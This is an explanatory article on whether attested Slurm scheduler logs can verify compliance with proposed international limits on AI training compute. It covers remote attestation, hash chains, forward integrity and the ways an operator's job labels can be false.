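# What an attested scheduler log proves about AI workloads, and what it leaves to the operator's word

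## What is an attested scheduler log, and why would an inspector want one?

An attested scheduler log is a record of the jobs that ran in a data center, written by software whose identity an outsider can check remotely using security hardware. The scheduler is the program that assigns a cluster's machines to users, so its log lists who used which chips and when. Large clusters already keep scheduler logs. Attested logs matter for AI governance because countries may one day agree to limit how AI chips are used, and each country would then want evidence about how the others use theirs.

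The operator runs the data center and makes claims about how it is used. The inspector checks those claims, perhaps for a regulator or a foreign government. Much of the technical literature calls the operator the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier".

### Training, inference and the rules proposed for them

A modern AI model is essentially a file of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, compute how each weight should change to reduce the error in the output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Inference is using the trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The same machines can also do computing unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation. A job's workload type is training, inference, or non-AI computing.

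Most proposals for international limits on AI target training. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, they usually set a threshold of training computation and regulate any AI that exceeds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the more detailed drafts, measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on the kind of numbers that make up a model. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller training runs would need neither. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

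Under this draft, people could keep using existing models. A large training run produces a new model whose abilities nobody can confidently predict. Existing models do useful work, and Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running them would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that this could change, and write that if a model that is dangerous to run already exists, the controls must also cover inference.

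*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary, because models gain more and more ability from extra computation at the time of use and from adaptation after the main training run, which takes comparatively little compute. But any rule that treats training and inference differently still needs someone to tell them apart.

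No such agreement is in force. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 have no verification mechanism, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Research on verification prepares for a deal that governments may or may not want. One reason to do it early, given in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is that countries may cooperate on more risks if they are confident that the others are keeping their commitments.

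### Why the inspector cannot simply look

Satellites can find large buildings with large power lines, but they are unlikely to show whether a data center does AI at all, let alone which kind, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Training and inference are hard to tell apart even up close. They run on the same chips, and Scher and Thiergart attribute the difficulty to the fact that "both consist of basic arithmetic operations", mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers.

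Training and inference differ in ways an instrument could detect. A large training run links thousands of chips that must constantly exchange weight updates, while efficient inference needs groups of a few dozen to a few hundred. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that cloud companies can probably already distinguish their customers' training from their inference with the data they have. An inspector has a harder task, because a cloud company runs the machines it is checking, while an inspector depends on an operator who may have something to hide. Such an operator can disguise training, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of slowing a run by 20 percent so that it looks like inference. Even so, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect one common form of training hidden among declared inference.

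The inspector could also ask to read all the code. That would answer many questions, but the code and weights of a leading AI model are among the most valuable secrets a company or state may have, and few operators would show them to a rival. Inspectors therefore need evidence that reveals less. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists the operator's own declaration of its workloads as one possible verification method, alongside resident inspectors, cameras and sensors. A scheduler log is about the easiest declaration to provide, since it already exists and takes up a few lines per job.

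A scheduler log also records little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which declarations would include model weights, training and usage data, and training code, all under technology that keeps them confidential. A scheduler log contains none of these, so it is easy to hand over but gives the inspector little to check a job's description against.

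### What a scheduler does and what it writes down

A cluster is a large number of servers, each typically holding several GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on). Many people want to use the servers at once, so a scheduler manages access. One widely used scheduler is Slurm, an open-source program for Linux clusters. According to the documentation from its developer, SchedMD, Slurm allocates machines to users for a period of time, starts and monitors the work on those machines, and manages the queue of waiting jobs.

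In Slurm, a central program makes these decisions, and a small program on every server waits for work, executes it and reports back. An optional database stores the history of all jobs. An entry in such a history might look like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 |
| User | serving-team |
| Job name | chat-serve-eu |
| Label | inference |
| Chips | 256 GPUs |
| Start | 3 November 2026, 08:00 |
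| End | 13 November 2026, 08:00 |

The job held 256 chips for 240 hours, or 61,440 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour). The scheduler needs the number of chips and the times to do its work, but not the label. It starts job 48213 the same way whether the job serves a chatbot or trains a new one. The label "inference" is in the record because a person or one of the operator's tools put it there.

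### How a log becomes hard to forge

Without added protection, the log is a file on the operator's machine, and the operator can edit it. Some standard computer security tools can prevent this.

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a file that differs by one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. Anyone who records the hash of a huge file can therefore check years later whether the file has changed.

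A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the text, and the check fails if the text has changed or if somebody used a different private key. A valid signature shows which key signed which text, but not whether the text is true.

Hashes can also tie the entries of a log together. In a hash-chained log every new record includes the hash of the record before it. If *e*ₙ is the *n*-th entry and *H* the hash function, the log stores

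*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone changes the label in entry 500, *h*₅₀₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity and record-keeping for AI agents, describes a system that keeps a chain of this kind for every update to a language model, and says that nobody could feasibly alter an entry undetected. An inspector can rely on this only if they hold a recent hash from the original chain or have some other reason to believe that the log's keeper could not rebuild it. Otherwise, someone who controls the whole log could change an entry, recompute every hash from there on, and produce a consistent new chain.

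Security hardware can provide such a reason. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and therefore the people who administer it. Intel and AMD both sell processors with this feature. Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what is running inside. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) explains that the hardware hashes the program's code and signs the hash, called a code measurement, with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. The distant party compares the signed hash with a list of hashes of programs it recognizes.

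In outline, the operator and the inspector agree on a logging program, read its source code and note its hash. The operator runs the program in a trusted execution environment, where it creates its own signing key, and the attestation report ties that key to the program's hash. The program chains and signs every entry it writes. The inspector can then check the log's attestation, signatures and chain, and conclude that the approved software wrote the entries and that nobody has altered them since.

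The hardware may not deserve that much confidence yet. Baker and colleagues see reasons to think that determined attackers could break the versions now on the market. Even if the hardware and the cryptography are both secure, knowing where the entries came from does not tell the inspector what the chips did.

### Two questions for any check

Baker and colleagues offer a useful way to sort out what the inspector still needs to know. They start from the operator's declaration, meaning its statement of what its chips were doing, and ask whether the declared uses are in order and whether there are undeclared ones. Each question splits again, which gives four subgoals:

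- **1.A:** The declared uses are accurate. The operator actually did the training or inference that it claims.
- **1.B:** The declared uses, if accurate, comply with the rules. An operator might openly list a training run that is over the limit.
- **2.A:** There are no large undeclared uses of the clusters that the inspector knows about.
- **2.B:** There are no large clusters that the inspector does not know about.

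If all four hold, no large violation can have taken place. If one of them is easy to get around, the strength of the others hardly matters, because a sensible cheat will pick the easiest route. (Small violations spread over several subgoals could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest a margin in the thresholds.)

Subgoals 1.A and 2.A are the relevant ones for a scheduler log. The first is to check that the log's labels are true, for example that job 48213, labeled "inference", was inference. The second is to check that nothing ran on the same cluster without an entry in the log, which people who work on verification often call completeness. A log can meet either subgoal without meeting the other. No log from a known data center can rule out hidden clusters, so finding those is a job for customs officers and intelligence services. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without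 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording a cluster's network traffic, also limits its task to 1.A and 2.A.

### A cluster of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a data center runs 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, which is 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 GPU-hours. At the end of the month, the operator hands over an attested log that accounts for all of them. Jobs labeled "inference" make up 684,000 GPU-hours, or 95 percent, and jobs labeled "training" make up the other 36,000. Baker and colleagues have larger clusters in mind, with thousands of chips running for months, but the arithmetic is the same at any size.

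The labels matter because the draft treaty sets thresholds for training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would need 7.3 days, or about 2,800 GPU-hours, to perform 10^22 FLOP of training under realistic but optimistic assumptions. If the 1,000 GPUs are H100s and train at the same rate, the declared training amounts to roughly 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. As a single run, it would need approval but would be far below the threshold for a ban.

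If the 684,000 hours declared as inference were really training, however, they would come to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the prohibited level. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 GPU-hours, so the operator could hide one by falsely labeling 41 percent of the "inference" hours, equivalent to five jobs the size of number 48213.

Because the log shows no idle chips, an undeclared job would have to run during hours that the log already assigns to something else.

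Suppose the inspector checks the attestation, the signatures and the chain, and finds no problems. The log shows 684,000 GPU-hours of inference and 36,000 of training, and the inspector still has to decide how much of that to believe.

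## What exactly does a valid attestation prove?

When the attestation, the signatures and the chain all pass, the inspector knows that the approved program wrote the log. This does not prove what the 1,000 GPUs did, because the program could only use the information that reached it. We assume throughout that the cryptography holds and that nobody has physically attacked the security hardware.

### From power-on to a signed entry

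The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which engineers cite as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops the internet's technical standards, published it as general guidance. The document assigns roles, and a logging system would fill them roughly like this:

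| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces Evidence about its own software | The server that runs the logging program |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the Evidence | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the values that the Evidence should contain | The operator and the inspector, who agreed on the program |
| Verifier | Checks the Evidence | The inspector |
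| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The inspector's government or regulator |

In this vocabulary, Evidence consists of Claims, each a "piece of asserted information" such as the hash of a program. The Verifier appraises Evidence about software and is not expected to determine what a data center is used for, so its job is narrower here than in the AI governance literature.

A server starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel loads the logging program. In the layered attestation that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each stage computes a hash of the next stage's code before handing over control. A malicious kernel could report the hash of a good kernel once it is running, but it cannot change the hash that the bootloader already computed and stored out of the kernel's reach.

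Nothing measures the program in read-only memory. The inspector accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it in a statement that RFC 9334 calls an Endorsement. In a trusted execution environment, the chain of measurements can be shorter because the processor measures the isolated program, but the inspector still relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the processor.

Next, the inspector needs to know that the measurements are not a recording. An operator could save a report from a server in good order and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the inspector sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that they use only once, and the hardware signs it together with the measurements. Write *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ for the hashes of the bootloader, the kernel and the logging program, *n* for the nonce, and *K* for a public key that the logging program has created. The Evidence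 is then

*E* = (*m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃, *H*(*K*), *n*),

with the hardware's signature on *E*. Since nobody could have predicted *n*, the hardware must have signed after the inspector chose it.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the hardware may sign values that are already old. This matters little for a hash taken at start-up, which should be as old as the last restart, but it matters more for the times in a scheduler log. They also report that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and no trustworthy one outside to use. The start time of job 48213, 08:00 on 3 November, may therefore come from a clock that the operator can set. An inspector could narrow down when entries were written by sending a new nonce every morning and having the program add it to the chain and return the signed result at once. Any entry between Tuesday's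 nonce and Wednesday's must then have been written between those two mornings, though the job itself may have started at some other time.

The inspector now checks the hardware's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ with the reference values, which are the hashes of the approved versions. Every software update changes a hash, so somebody has to keep the list of reference values current. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) point out that this list grows exponentially on ordinary computers, because users can install any subset of the available patches. Ten independent patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Haldar et al. consider the task manageable for closed systems such as cash machines. A server that only keeps a log is more like a cash machine than a personal computer.

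Matching hashes show that some genuine processor is running the approved program, but the inspector also has to know which processor it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. An inspector who accepted any genuine processor could receive a valid attestation from a server in an office, unconnected to the GPUs. To rule this out, the inspector would need a list of the keys of particular servers, drawn up in the data center.

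The key *K* also prevents the operator from attesting the approved logging program and then writing the log with a different one. Haldar and colleagues note the general form of this attack, in which an attacker could attest with one program and do all further communication with another. The approved program never releases the private half of *K*, and the hardware signs the hash of the public half along with the measurements, as in *E* above. If an entry's signature matches *K*, the program that the hardware measured must have signed it.

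### What the inspector learns from a record

Let *P* be the approved program and *r* a record that carries its signature. Let *x* stand for everything the program took in before it wrote *r*, including the scheduler's messages, the clock readings and its own earlier entries. If all the checks pass, the inspector learns that

*r* = *P*(*x*) for some input *x*.

The inspector has *r* and knows *P* from reading its source code, and can infer quite a lot about *x* from the two. If *P* copies labels without changing them, then an entry labeled "inference" means that a message with that label arrived. If *P* refuses any job that would bring the number of GPUs in use above 1,000, then the GPU counts stated in the messages it accepted never totaled more than 1,000 at once.

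But *x* is only a collection of messages. The formula has no term for the GPUs, and the attestation does not connect the messages to anything the GPUs did, so the inspector cannot conclude from it that *x* describes what actually happened.

A simple test shows which claims a record can support. Take all the situations that the operator could have arranged, and write *R*(*w*) for the record that the program would write in situation *w*. Then:

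*r* supports a claim *C* only if *C* is true in every situation *w* for which *R*(*w*) = *r*.

If the claim is false in even one of these situations, the operator may have arranged exactly that one, and the record gives the inspector no way to tell. Consider the entry for job 48213, which has the name "chat-serve-eu", the label "inference", 256 GPUs and ten days. At least three situations could lie behind it:

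- The GPUs run a chatbot for European users.
- The GPUs train a new model. The operator's staff submitted the training code under the name "chat-serve-eu" and chose the label "inference".
- The GPUs sit idle for ten days. The job reserves them and does nothing.

The logging program receives the same message and writes the same record in all three cases. "Job 48213 was inference" is true only of the chatbot, and "256 GPUs were busy for ten days" is false of the idle job, so the record supports neither claim. It does support the claim that a message describing job 48213 as inference reached the approved program, because that is true whatever the GPUs were doing.

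What a valid attestation proves depends on what the operator can arrange. If the inspector also has a reading from a power meter that the operator cannot influence, the inspector can rule out any situation that doesn't fit both the record and the reading, probably including an idle job.

This test is strict, and an inspector might reasonably believe things that fail it, perhaps because the operator has a good reputation or would gain little from a hidden training run. But the inspector had those reasons to trust the operator before the log arrived. The attestation adds nothing to them, because an operator who mislabels a job gets the same valid signatures as one who labels it correctly.

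### Loaded, executed, unaltered and true

It is easy to hear "the attestation is valid" and conclude that the log is right. At least four separate statements lie between the two:

- **Loaded:** the approved code was in the machine's memory.
- **Executed:** the processor actually ran that code.
- **Unaltered:** the output that the inspector received is the output that the code produced.
- **True:** the output is a correct description of the world.

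In the most basic kind of remote attestation, a device answers a challenge with an authenticated hash of its memory. *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) argues that this does not even prove that the code in memory ran. The code may never have started, or it may have crashed halfway. Malware could also run its own code, then copy the approved code back into place before answering the challenge. The answer also does not tie any particular output to the code. According to the paper, early attestation designs oversimplified this, which led to the mistaken conclusion that attestation directly proves execution.

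Their own design does yield one. They built it for very small devices such as sensors, whose processors address about 64 kilobytes of memory, and described it first in a preprint, *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019). It adds a circuit that watches the processor and controls a single bit called EXEC, which no software on the device can write. The circuit sets EXEC to 1 when the processor reaches the first instruction of the approved code. It resets EXEC to 0 if

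- the processor leaves the code before the last instruction, or an interrupt breaks in;
- anything changes the code or the challenge after the run has started;
- anything other than the approved code changes the output.

Afterwards the device computes

proof = HMAC(*k*, code, output, challenge, EXEC, …),

where HMAC is a kind of hash that only someone with the secret key *k* can compute. The party that sent the challenge also has the key. It computes the same value from the code it expects, the output it received and EXEC = 1. If the two values match, the approved code ran from beginning to end after the challenge arrived, and it produced this output. The extra hardware is modest. Compared with the same processor with attestation alone, the circuit needs about 2 percent more registers and 12 percent more logic.

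A logging server does not need this particular circuit. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that larger processors with trusted execution environments, such as Intel's, can already produce authenticated outputs. In the design described above, the approved program authenticates each entry by signing it with a private key that exists only inside the program. A valid signature therefore means that the program ran at least far enough to sign the entry, and that nobody has changed the entry since.

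A proof of execution does not establish that the output is true. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues demonstrate their design with a fire sensor that reports temperature and humidity to a fire department. The software reads the temperature from a fixed memory address wired directly to the sensor. The proof shows that the reported number came from that address and that malware did not replace it, which is what they mean by sensors that "cannot lie". But if someone holds a lighter under the sensor, the fire department receives a valid proof of a very high temperature, which is accurate for the air at the sensor but does not mean the building is on fire.

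A job label is weaker evidence than the fire sensor's reading. The reading has a physical cause, so anyone who wants a false alarm has to heat something, whereas a person can put the label "inference" in the log just by typing it.

### A hash identifies a program but does not describe its behavior

So far we have assumed that the inspector knows what *P* does, but the attestation only identifies which file is running. Haldar and colleagues regard this as the most serious shortcoming of remote attestation, because someone who asks for an attestation wants to know how the software on another machine will behave. In their example, an inspector who learns that a machine runs exactly version 5.1 of the email program Outlook still doesn't know whether the program obeys a given security policy. People assume that it does because the vendor says so.

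An inspector who has read a logging program's source code is better placed than someone who relies on a vendor, but may have missed a bug. In the formula *r* = *P*(*x*), *P* is the actual program, bugs included. Suppose the program reserves 64 characters for a job's name and fails to check the length. The operator submits a job with a much longer name, and the excess characters overwrite part of the program's memory, causing it to write an entry for a job that nobody submitted. The entry still carries a valid signature, and the program's hash still matches the reference value, because the hardware computed the hash at start-up. The formula *r* = *P*(*x*) also still holds, since *x* includes the malicious name.

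Proofs of execution do not solve this problem, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explicitly leave it aside. They suggest that the party requesting the proof look for bugs in advance, by automated testing or by mathematically proving the program correct. That is hard for a whole operating system, but more realistic for a short program that only keeps a log.

Haldar and colleagues propose a more general remedy, semantic remote attestation. The program runs inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that executes the program's instructions and can observe and restrict them. A remote party first attests the virtual machine by its hash, as usual, then has it check specific properties of the program and report the results. Because the virtual machine controls the program as it runs, these checks can cover properties of the program's current state and inputs. Haldar and colleagues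 built a prototype and tried it on two applications, a peer-to-peer network and a system that distributes computations over many machines.

Applied to a scheduler log, this could establish that the logging program never discards a message, or that every message carried one of three permitted labels. An inspector would learn more about *P* and *x* from these facts than from a hash. But even a complete analysis of the program and its inputs could not establish whether the label "inference" fits what 256 GPUs did for ten days, because the accuracy of a label can't be determined from the message that contains it.

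### Protection against rewriting the past

An attested log must also resist tampering long after the program wrote it. An operator who labeled everything correctly in November might want to change those labels in January. Cryptographers worked on this problem well before anyone considered it for AI data centers.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that keeps a log and that an attacker may take over at some time *t*. They want to protect the entries from before *t*. The machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses a new key for each entry, computes that key from the last one with a hash function,

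*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ),

and erases the old key. With the current key it authenticates the latest link of a hash chain that covers all entries so far. Suppose that the attacker arrives after entry 500. They find *A*₅₀₁ in memory and can compute all later keys. To change entry 300 without leaving a trace, however, they would need *A*₃₀₀, and nobody knows a practical way to run a hash function backwards. They can still delete entries, even the whole file, but the trusted machine will notice at the next contact. It knows *A*₀ and can recompute every key.

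Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define this property, called forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey state its limit at the start of their paper. Once attackers control the machine, it will log whatever they want, and no security measure can protect the entries from then on. In a 2006 mailing list message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey again wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

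In a data center, the possible attacker is the operator, who has owned the logging server from the start, so there is no period before *t* when the inspector could simply rely on the machine. A trusted execution environment partly helps by keeping the signing key from the operator, who then cannot write entries directly. But the operator can more easily get a false entry into the log by sending the approved program a false label. Forward integrity then protects that entry just as it would a true one.

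Protecting a false entry can still help the inspector. Suppose a former employee reveals in March that job 48213 trained a model. If the operator could edit the log, they could change the label to "training" and claim they had declared the run all along. Forward integrity prevents this and gives the inspector lasting proof of what the operator declared in November. Sending each entry to the inspector as soon as the program writes it, or regularly publishing the latest hash of the chain to outside witnesses, would have the same effect. Schneier and Kelsey say their method is only of interest where there is no reliable, permanent connection to a trusted machine.

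### Attesting the inputs as well

The inputs could technically be attested too. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe Flicker, an earlier system for larger computers, which attests the code that ran together with its inputs and outputs. A logging program could similarly include the hash *H*(*x*) in every record. The inspector would then know that *r* = *P*(*x*) for a particular *x*, rather than only for some *x*.

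The log would prove more if the program also received every job's launch script, the list of commands that starts the job, and recorded the script's hash. If the inspector asked in March about job 48213, which started in November, the operator would have to produce the original script, because any other script would have a different hash. The inspector could then read the script and check whether it looks like a chatbot's.

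The hash identifies the script that the logging program received, but it does not show that the servers ran that script or that the script does what it appears to do. In all three situations described earlier, the operator could send the logging program the same harmless script and then run something else on the GPUs, or nothing. The record, including the hash, would be identical each time, so the claim "job 48213 was inference" would still fail the test.

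The inspector might respond by attesting the source of the input. If a second approved program *Q* produced *x* from some earlier input *y*, the record is

*r* = *P*(*Q*(*y*)),

and the question becomes where *y* came from. A third program could answer that, and so on, but at some point the chain reaches an input that no attested program produced, such as a file, a keystroke or an electrical signal. How much the extra programs help depends on what that input is. If *y* is a label that an employee typed, the inspector has gained nothing. If *y* is the electric current flowing into the GPUs, an operator who wants a false reading has to change the current or interfere with the instrument, and may find it difficult to do either while training a model.

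## Which entries does the operator control, and how can honest software record something false?

How much an inspector can conclude from a log entry depends on where it came from. A person types some of the inputs, the operator's administrators set some in configuration files, the scheduler computes others, and instruments inside the servers supply the rest. Slurm is a good example because its developer, SchedMD, documents the fields Slurm records.

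### The fields of a Slurm record

The manual for *sacct*, SchedMD's command for displaying job records, lists about 120 fields, none of which holds a job's workload type. The closest by name is the "workload characterization key", but SchedMD defines it as an arbitrary string for grouping accounts. An operator who wanted to label jobs "training" or "inference" would have to put the label in a free-text field, such as the comment.

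Users fill in several fields when they submit a job. According to SchedMD's *sbatch* manual, the comment and the name of the account that Slurm charges for the job can be any text. If the user gives no job name, Slurm uses the file name of the script. The user may therefore have chosen the name "chat-serve-eu" to describe job 48213, or Slurm may have taken it from the script's file name.

Administrators decide what users can choose from. They group servers into partitions in Slurm's main configuration file, described in SchedMD's *slurm.conf* manual. They can also make Slurm refuse jobs from users who have no registered link to an account, or jobs without a valid workload characterization key. An operator could use these keys to make every user label a job "training", "inference" or "other". Slurm would then reject a misspelled key, but it would accept a training job labeled "inference".

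The same file determines what the record contains. Slurm stores a job's comment and script only if administrators switch this on, and the "nojobs" setting stops it from recording jobs at all.

Attestation adds the most to the entries that the scheduler produces itself, which are the job number, the choice of servers and the times. If we assume, in the inspector's favor, that Slurm's whole central program runs in a trusted execution environment and writes the log, it still copies the job name from a user's message. But it chooses the servers itself, so the attestation proves that the approved scheduler made that choice. It doesn't prove that the job then used the servers. SchedMD defines the state "running" as "Job currently has an allocation", which would also be true of a job that does nothing.

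The table sorts the main fields by origin.

| Field | Who supplies it | What attestation adds | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job name, comment | User | Nobody has changed the text since Slurm received it | The user typed something untrue or kept an old text |
| Requested time | User | Same | The user asked for far more than the job needed |
| Account | User, from a list that administrators can enforce | Same, and the approved scheduler applied the list it had | One team's account pays for another team's work |
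| Partition | Administrators define it | The approved scheduler placed the job in this group of servers | A partition called "inference" can run any program |
| Administrator's comment | Administrators | Nobody has changed the text since Slurm received it | The administrator wrote something untrue |
| Job number | Scheduler | The approved scheduler issued it | Little room for error, but it describes nothing about the work |
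| Servers and number of GPUs | Scheduler | The approved scheduler reserved them for this job | The job left them idle, or other work ran on them too |
| Start, end, state | Scheduler, from a clock and the servers' reports | The approved scheduler wrote these values | Somebody set the clock wrong, or a server reported a false end |
| Energy | Sensors and controllers in the servers | Nobody has changed the number since Slurm received it | The controller sent a wrong number, or several jobs shared the server |
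| GPU use | Software on the servers | Same | The software on the server reported a wrong number |

Attestation is useful even for the fields that users fill in. In ordinary Slurm, a user can change a job's account after submission, and Slurm has commands for editing a finished job's comment. A hash-chained log would keep the original text and show the edit as a later entry.

Several of the errors in the last column can occur even when the operator is honest. If a cluster contains different types of GPU and a job does not specify one, SchedMD warns that the recorded type may not match the one the job received. This could matter a great deal, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts operations, and a newer chip may perform several times as many per hour. Slurm collects energy figures per server, so they are accurate only for jobs that had their servers to themselves. Some operating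 systems report a job's resource use incompletely, and the display command then shows the missing values as zeros, which readers cannot distinguish from real ones.

The inspector would learn more from the script than from the name, if the operator stores the script. But according to SchedMD, the script is the only user file that Slurm transfers. The program that the script starts, and the model and data that the program reads, reach the servers without passing through the scheduler. An operator could also measure those files and any containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). The inspector would then know more of the code, but still not the purpose of the run.

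### How accurate are the fields that users fill in?

Supercomputer centers have decades of experience with such fields, mostly from users who have no reason to lie. Researchers have studied the requested time most closely. A user must state in advance how long a job may run, and the scheduler kills any job that exceeds the limit, so the user loses the work and has to queue again.

Users therefore request more time than their jobs need. In interviews for *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), scientists explained that they could not predict how much other people's jobs would slow down the shared file system. The study cites an earlier analysis of machines at NERSC, a large American computing center, in which 60 percent of jobs needed only half the time requested.

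Users of other systems also request far more time than their jobs need. On ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, they requested on average about 8 times the actual run time, and on a smaller machine called Cirrus about 6 times, according to *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022). The most common reason was that they picked a default value such as an hour or a day. In the *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), from a French center for particle physics, the median completed job used about 10 percent of its time limit. At that rate, a ten-day job like number 48213 would have had a limit of 100 days. The median was higher on the American supercomputer Theta, at about 36.5 percent over 6.5 years of jobs, according to *SafeWall* (2026).

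Users have some idea how long their jobs take, but they treat the field as a safety limit. It works well for that purpose, since the requested time was too short in only 1.4 percent of cases in the data that *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026) analyzes. *TARE* (2026) adds that users' estimates are especially valuable for the jobs that consume the most resources, which are also the ones an inspector would care about. In the French figures, too, the median rises above 20 percent when longer jobs are given more weight. The field is informative, but as a forecast it would often be wrong by a factor of several.

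All of these studies measure error by comparing the run time a user requested with the actual run time, both of which Slurm records. A workload label can't be checked this way because Slurm doesn't record the job's true type. An honest user may well find it easier to choose between "training" and "inference" than to predict a run time, but nobody can tell from the log how often users choose correctly.

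Job names are closer to labels, and administrators have found them unreliable often enough that researchers have built tools to avoid depending on them. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) reports that the staff of a supercomputer center generally know little about the software on their machines beyond job names and file names, which users can change at will. Many names are uninformative by accident. Compilers, which turn source code into executable programs, often call their output "a.out", so unrelated programs end up with the same name.

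Python programs are a particular problem because the computer runs a general program, called an interpreter, which then runs the user's script. The file name identifies only the interpreter. In the data that Jakobsche and colleagues collected, one version of the interpreter appeared in 30 jobs, which used 27 different scripts between them. Much of the software for training and running AI models is in Python, so an inspector of AI workloads would meet this problem constantly.

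An earlier tool, XALT, records each executable file's location, its cryptographic hash and the software libraries it loads. The hash matches only exact copies of a file, and using a different compiler is enough to change it. The climate model ICON appeared in the data as 175 different executables across 64 jobs, so a list of approved hashes would have needed 175 entries for what ICON's users would call one program.

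SIREN uses fuzzy hashes instead. This method cuts a file into pieces according to its content, hashes each piece and joins the results, so that similar files get similar hashes. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. Jakobsche and colleagues tried this on LUMI, a European supercomputer that uses Slurm, with 12 volunteers who ran 13,448 jobs between December 2024 and March 2025. One program's name and location didn't reveal what it was. They compared it with the known programs on six features, including the file itself, the readable text inside it and the names of its functions, and found a version of ICON that scored 100 on all six.

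The researchers point out, however, that they had taken the names of the "known" programs from file names and locations, so the match showed only that the unknown program was the same as one a user had called "icon". The libraries it loaded, several of them typical of climate simulation, provided independent evidence for the identification.

SIREN also depended on the volunteers to load it themselves, and it did not cover programs inside containers or programs that carry their libraries within a single file. Even when it works perfectly, it identifies only the software a job uses. Training and inference can use the same software, so an inspector who learned that job 48213 ran a common AI library would still not know whether the job was training or inference.

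### False labels

Other people's carelessness can make the record false, but an operator can also do so deliberately, most simply by labeling a training job "inference".

Every step of the attestation still passes, because the label is part of the input and no step examines whether the input is true.

Honest people can produce the same record by mistake. Jakobsche and colleagues mention that jobs sometimes load software they do not need because the user copied somebody else's script. A label can be copied the same way: if a team reuses the script of an old chatbot job to train a model and forgets to update the comment, the log will show the training run as inference.

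In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, the operator would declare not only the label but also which memory locations or data packets will hold the model and the data. Approved software could then test this detailed declaration against the code and the chips' activity. Without such a test, the detailed declaration passes through the attestation just as the single word does, whether it is true or false.

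### True labels on programs that take later inputs

A label can also be true of the program but wrong about what the program did. Many programs take their instructions from a configuration file or network message that they read only after they start. The Python interpreter is an extreme case, since its hash is the same whether the script trains a model or runs one.

*TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with a small program that checks a variable called "auth" and takes one of two routes through its code depending on the value. Both routes are legitimate and leave the code in memory unchanged, so ordinary remote attestation gives the same result for either. Such attestation also fails to detect an attacker who exploits a bug to force the program onto a third route that its programmers never intended.

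One answer is control-flow attestation, in which the device keeps a protected log of every jump the program makes from one part of its code to another. The device signs this log together with the hash of the code, so the inspector can trace the path the program took. Caulfield and colleagues built a version for microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and appliances. When the log's memory is full, their device stops the program, sends the log off and waits for a reply before continuing.

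This seems unlikely to work for a ten-day job on 256 GPUs, because the log would be enormous and the constant pauses would make the job very inefficient. The inspector would also learn only which route the processor took through the code, and would still have to work out whether the numbers the GPUs were multiplying belonged to a model in training or one in use.

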